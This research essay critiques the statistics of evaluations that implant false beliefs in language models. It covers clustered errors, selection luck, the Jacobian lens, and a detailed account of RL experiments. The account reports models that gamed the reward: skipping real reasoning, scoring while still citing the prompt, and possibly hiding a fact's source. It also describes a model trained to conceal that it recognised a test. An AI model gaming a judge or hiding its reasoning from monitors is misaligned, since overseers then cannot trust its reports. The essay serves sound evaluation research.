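Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. A standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if researchers repeated the test with a new sample, and the clustered version accounts for correlated answers within a group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Many evaluations still omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026)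 that standard errors from typical pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

A standard formula from survey research shows how much clustering matters. With *m* questions per fact, it multiplies the variance of the score by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between answers about the same fact. Take an invented category of five facts with 40 questions each, an implanted belief rate of 60% and a ρ of 0.5. The formula gives 20.5, so the 200 answers are worth about ten independent ones. The margin of error grows from about 7 percentage points to 31. Doubling the number of questions per fact would hardly help, whereas spreading the same 200 questions over ten facts would nearly double the effective sample.

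The value of ρ for belief tests is unknown, and it varies a lot between other kinds of test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at 0.74 for maths problems that share a template but only 0.037 for software tasks from the same code repository. Drawing 100 maths problems from 10 templates instead of 100 raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Belief tests are probably more like the maths problems, because all the questions about a fact depend on whether the same training run worked.

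Correcting for clusters is difficult when there are only a few. A common method is to resample whole clusters, which here means drawing facts at random with replacement, keeping all the answers for each one, and recalculating the score thousands of times. Qiu found that intervals made this way, which should contain the true score 95% of the time, did so only 85% of the time with 10 maths templates. With software repositories, they did so 91% of the time for eight, 82% for four and 53% for two. Slocum and colleagues have five facts in three of their four categories, so resampling them would probably understate the uncertainty.

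Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and uses it to widen the ordinary interval. On the maths problems and software tasks, this brought coverage back to 93–98% for the share of problems solved in a single attempt. Belief researchers could do the same if studies published their scores for each fact.

The error bars in Slocum and colleagues' charts of generality are standard deviations across facts. They show how much results vary between facts, not how precisely the study measured the average. Under the usual formula for small samples, a 95% interval for an average of five facts extends about 1.24 standard deviations each way, which is wider than the error bar, while the interval for the nine egregious facts extends about 0.77 standard deviations and is narrower.

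Even that formula is doubtful for belief scores, because it assumes roughly bell-shaped data and the scores often cluster near 0 or 1. Five facts scoring 1.0, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would have an interval from 0.38 to 1.20, although no score can exceed 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that error bars based on the central limit theorem are usually much too small for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends Bayesian and other alternatives. With five facts, it is also easy to print all the scores.

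### Comparing models fact by fact

Comparisons between models can be much more precise than the individual scores, because a fact that is hard to implant with one method is usually hard to implant with another. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question and then analysing the differences. For belief tests, researchers can average each model's answers for each fact first. In this illustration, the facts vary widely but the gap between the models doesn't:

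| Fact | SDF model | Prompted model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.22 to 0.56 if we treat the two columns as unrelated samples, and from 0.14 to 0.20 if we pair them by fact.

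Pairing can't fully make up for having so few facts. The sign test uses only which model did better on each fact and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Even if SDF does better on all five facts, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, though doing better on six out of six would pass.

Sutradhar and Roger's push-back result shows why both corrections matter. If all 320 conversations were independent, the 8-point gain from RL would be about two standard errors, which is barely statistically significant. If answers about the same fact had a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be only about 1.3 standard errors. Both models were compared on the same 80 facts, so a paired analysis might restore some of the lost precision, but it would require the results for each fact.

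Studies with more than two models also make many comparisons. Slocum and colleagues compare four models in four fact categories, and their main generality and robustness charts cover seven tests, which allows 168 pairwise comparisons. If none of the differences were real, about eight would pass a 5% significance test by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered analysis to any number of models by analysing all their results in one statistical model. This method could compare the unmodified, prompted, SDF and true-fact control models together in belief tests, with facts as the clusters, but the analysis would still have to allow for the number of comparisons.

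### These facts or facts like them?

How much uncertainty to report also depends on what the score is meant to describe. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). A claim about Slocum and colleagues' nine egregious facts needs to allow only for randomness in training, answering and grading, while one about egregious facts in general must also allow for the choice of those nine.

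An interval can cover one source of uncertainty and leave out another. In Sutradhar and Roger's test of real and invented names, the SDF models averaged 0.620 on the invented names, with a 95% interval from 0.534 to 0.705. Sutradhar and Roger calculated the interval by resampling the pairs of names, so it covers how the average might change with different names, but not how it might change if they had trained the models on a different set of 25 false facts.

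No statistical formula can fully justify generalizing from hand-picked facts, because the researchers may have chosen ones that make good stories or are easy to write questions about. Drawing test facts at random from a large bank, such as Sutradhar and Roger's 10,280, would make generalizing easier to justify. But the results would then describe the kind of falsehood that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the bank, tends to invent.

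## What happens when a belief score is used to choose or train the method?

Error bars are calculated as if researchers chose their method before seeing its scores. But researchers usually try several versions and keep the best, so the winning score reflects both a real advantage and luck. Training a model on the score causes a bigger problem, because the model can learn any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that has little to do with belief.

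### Picking the best prompt and the best recipe

Slocum and colleagues gave their prompted model the system prompt that scored best of 20 on Context Comparison. Luck can inflate a score selected this way. Suppose, as an invented example, that all 20 prompts are equally good, and each would make the model side with the false account half the time. If each prompt is tested on 40 independent questions, the best of the 20 will score about 65% on average, but that same prompt would average 50% on new questions.

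This kind of luck inflates only the prompted model's score on the test used to choose the prompt, here Context Comparison. On other tests, a different prompt might even have scored higher. The prompt that works best when a model compares two accounts won't necessarily hold up best in a four-turn debate, and a prompt chosen for debates might have narrowed SDF's lead there.

Slocum and colleagues refined all three methods (SDF, prompting and AlphaEdit) and reported the best version of each, but SDF had much more to adjust. They tried revising the documents once and twice, but the second revision didn't help. They also compared seven ways of reducing salience, looking for one that kept belief high. One of these left the first third of each document out of the training loss. They measured belief with tests that also appear in their main results. If SDF got more attempts than the other two methods,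 that could exaggerate its lead over them.

Slocum and colleagues developed their pipeline on Llama 3 70B, which then showed the strongest belief when they compared model families. Scores for Gemma, and for Qwen 3 with reasoning switched off, were sometimes 20% lower on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison. The researchers say they can't tell whether facts are easier to implant in Llama or whether they had tuned the method to it. Such tuning would favour Llama over the other families, and would also favour SDF over the other methods in the main comparison, which used a Llama model.

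The tuning probably doesn't explain most of SDF's success. Differences between model families were usually small at similar model sizes, and the method also worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, although the researchers had to use synthetic conversations instead of documents for those. Developing the pipeline again on Gemma and checking whether Gemma then outperformed the other families could settle the question.

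### Rewarding the score itself

After prompt-conditioned SDF, Sutradhar and Roger's model often acted on the fact in its tag but named the tag as the source. They then added reinforcement learning (RL), which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model answered each prompt eight times, and a judge read each answer and the reasoning before it. The reward was 1 if the answer acted on the false fact and never named the tag or system prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. This reward is nearly the same as their main measure, belief without citing.

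As in the document training, the mix included ordinary instructions with no relevant fact, on which the model was rewarded for matching the original model's answer. The reported run had 150 steps of 256 answers each, or 38,400 answers, which gives a model many chances to find answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

Sutradhar and Roger tested the trained model on facts and question types that the training hadn't used, and most scores rose. The model also cited its prompt less often. On downstream tasks, it still fell short of single-fact SDF. The improvement extended to longer texts. Before RL, replacing the sentence in the tag with a news article or a policy document lowered Qwen3-8B's belief without citing from 0.77 to about 0.4. After RL, it was at least 0.69 in every format.

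Scores on questions that presuppose the truth were slightly lower after RL than before. In one example, the user asks about Tom Hanks's upcoming films, while the tagged fact is that he retired from acting in February 2026 to make pottery. Single-fact SDF did better on these questions in every fact category. AKC facts also remained a weak point on all the generality tests.

### Believing the fact or hiding its source

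Sutradhar and Roger warn that RL might only train the model to stop mentioning the tag, without strengthening its belief in the fact. Before RL, the larger Qwen3.6-27B usually acted on the tagged fact but cited the prompt. If RL removed every mention of the prompt and changed nothing else, the model's score for belief without citing would rise from at most 20% to about 90%.

Early RL runs show that a model can get a high belief score while still citing the prompt. With a reward that gave some credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly, the belief rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions 78% to 93% of the answers that acted on the fact also cited the prompt. When the reward gave no credit for indirect references, the rate of belief without citing the prompt was about 0.54.

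Another version required at least 200 characters of reasoning, to stop the model from skipping it. Of the shortest passages that met the requirement, 95% reached the answer without much real reasoning. In a run with a high learning rate, the model wrote almost no reasoning and had a belief rate of 1.0, so a researcher who looked only at the scores would have picked that run as the best.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty kept its answers normal but stopped it from adopting the false facts, so the final runs used the ordinary instructions instead.

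### How the Jacobian lens works

Because the reward depends on everything the model writes, Sutradhar and Roger wanted a second measure that looks at activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to say, now or later in the text. Sutradhar and Roger turned it into a measure of disbelief in five steps:

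1. Record the model's activation at a middle layer as it processes a token. This is a long list of numbers, *h*.
2. Multiply *h* by a matrix, *J*, which estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the activations at the final layer. *J* is an average over many texts, so it reflects the activation's usual effect rather than its effect in one sentence.
3. Convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the model's own output step.
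4. Take the ten highest-scoring tokens and count the falsity words among them. The list has 15 English words, including "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese terms, because the lens gives words in both languages for Qwen.
5. Average the counts over tokens, facts and layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the formula

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

where norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the matrix that the model uses to turn final activations into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If the ten highest-scoring tokens at one point included "false" and "wrong", the count there would be 2.

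A low count means little without comparisons. These are the averages at the end of the tag, where the model has just finished reading the fact:

| Model and fact | Falsity words in the top ten | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 | Shows that the lens can pick up rejection |
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 | Shows that the tag alone doesn't produce falsity words |
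| SDF model, its own false fact | 0.006 | Gives the level for an implanted fact |
| SDF model, another SDF model's fact | 0.324 | Shows that SDF doesn't remove falsity words altogether |
| Prompt-conditioned model, false fact | 0.013 | The result in question |
| Prompt-conditioned model, true fact | 0.010 | Gives the same model's level for a truth |

Sutradhar and Roger also averaged the count over the words of whole answers and compared it with the count under an empty system prompt. The original model's count was much higher with a false fact than with no fact. The prompt-conditioned model's count for a false fact was about as low as an SDF model's for its own fact. The RL model also treated tagged falsehoods much like truths.

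This is good evidence that neither trained model marks the tagged fact as false in the way the original model does. It is weaker evidence about the effect of RL, because the count was already close to zero after document training and RL could hardly lower it. The count would also miss a model that RL had taught to hide where the fact came from, since the hidden thought would be something like "given" or "according to the prompt", which isn't on a list of falsity words. Counting words about the source before and after RL would test the warning more directly.

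### What the lens can miss

A fixed word list can also miss pretence. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly when the model was playing a character, but not when it was answering as itself. Neither word is on Sutradhar and Roger's English list, although the Chinese terms cover "fake" and "myth". A model that was only playing along with the tag might therefore get a low falsity count. Adding words about fiction and role-play would be an easy way to check for this.

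Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in words, including in its reasoning. They then checked whether the lens could predict the sign from earlier activations. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the lens scores a randomly chosen case with the sign higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

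With an extended word list, the lens had a median AUC of 0.717 across four sets of prompts, while another readout at the same point in the text got only 0.531. The higher figure is the best of 22 readouts at the most favourable position, so it probably benefits from selection as well. Linear probes weren't reliable either. Recognising a test is different from disbelieving a fact, but the experiment shows that finding nothing with the lens is weak evidence of absence when a model has learned not to say something.

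The lens also works with single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. It also says the lens is most informative in the intermediate layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The layers Sutradhar and Roger used are within that range, at 44% to 78% of the depth of their much smaller model.

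Their main results came from a lens fitted on the original model. Training could have changed how a model represents falsehood, and the old lens would then miss it, so they also fitted a new lens on each trained model. The results held. At the end of the tag, the counts for false and true facts differed by at most 0.004 in every trained model. However, each lens used only 24 short texts, compared with a thousand prompts in Gurnee and colleagues' work.

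Some of the readings also came from text another model had written. The original model rarely goes along with a false fact, so Sutradhar and Roger had it read the prompt-conditioned model's answers. They did the same with SDF models for facts those models hadn't learned. The trained models, however, read their own answers. The high counts may therefore partly reflect a clash with words the model reading them would never have chosen. The readings at the end of the tag avoid this problem because every model has read only the prompt by then, and they show a similar pattern.

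Making the lens independent of training is harder. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work to ask for them. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" appeared in the lens even without an interruption, and the model's score on a test of dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Training a model on what it would write can therefore change the lens readings too. Sutradhar and Roger trained on almost 500,000 documents, after an editing step had removed hedging and any hint of the true fact. This could have lowered the count by making the model less likely to output "false" after a tag.

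The change can still be more than superficial. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the activations linked to the new ethical words, the dishonesty score went back up to 0.22, so those activations were affecting what the model did. Sutradhar and Roger report no comparable experiment for falsity words, but they found that facts with higher counts survived push-back less often in the RL model (rank correlation −0.37). Before RL there was almost no relationship. The count may reflect real doubt in the RL model, but answers that reject a fact also contain words like "wrong", which could raise the count on their own.

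### Keeping some tests unused

Researchers can easily remove selection luck from the choice of a prompt by picking the best-scoring prompt on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half. They can develop a whole training method on some facts and one model family, then run it once on new facts and another family. They should also leave some kinds of test out of development. For example, they can't tune the method to a critique test if nobody looks at its results until the method is final.

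Sutradhar and Roger kept their test facts out of training and excluded any that were too similar to a training fact, with a limit of 0.85 on a standard measure of text similarity. But the same generator produced both the training and test facts, so they also used the two public datasets mentioned earlier. FEVER supplied human-written claims that Wikipedia evidence refutes, for example that Kuching is a province of Taiwan. RippleEdits supplied altered facts about well-known subjects, for example that the actor Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet.

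Before RL, belief without citing on these facts was about 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and Llama, versus about 0.78 on the researchers' own facts. After RL, it was between 0.74 and 1.00 across three model families, so the gain is not limited to facts in the style of the training set. But testing on new facts can't show whether the model has learned to satisfy the scoring rule, because they are scored by the same rule that RL rewarded.

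When a belief score is used to choose or train the method, researchers also need a measure that they have never optimised. The best candidate in this study is the set of questions that presuppose the truth, since RL didn't train on them and scores on them did not improve. If the researchers changed the reward to improve those scores, they would need a new test.

A control run could also estimate how much of the gain comes from the model learning not to mention the tag. Researchers could repeat the RL stage with only *true* facts in the tag, rewarding the model for using them without naming the source, and then test it on false ones. If belief without citing rose as much as in the original run, learning not to mention the tag would probably explain most of the gain.
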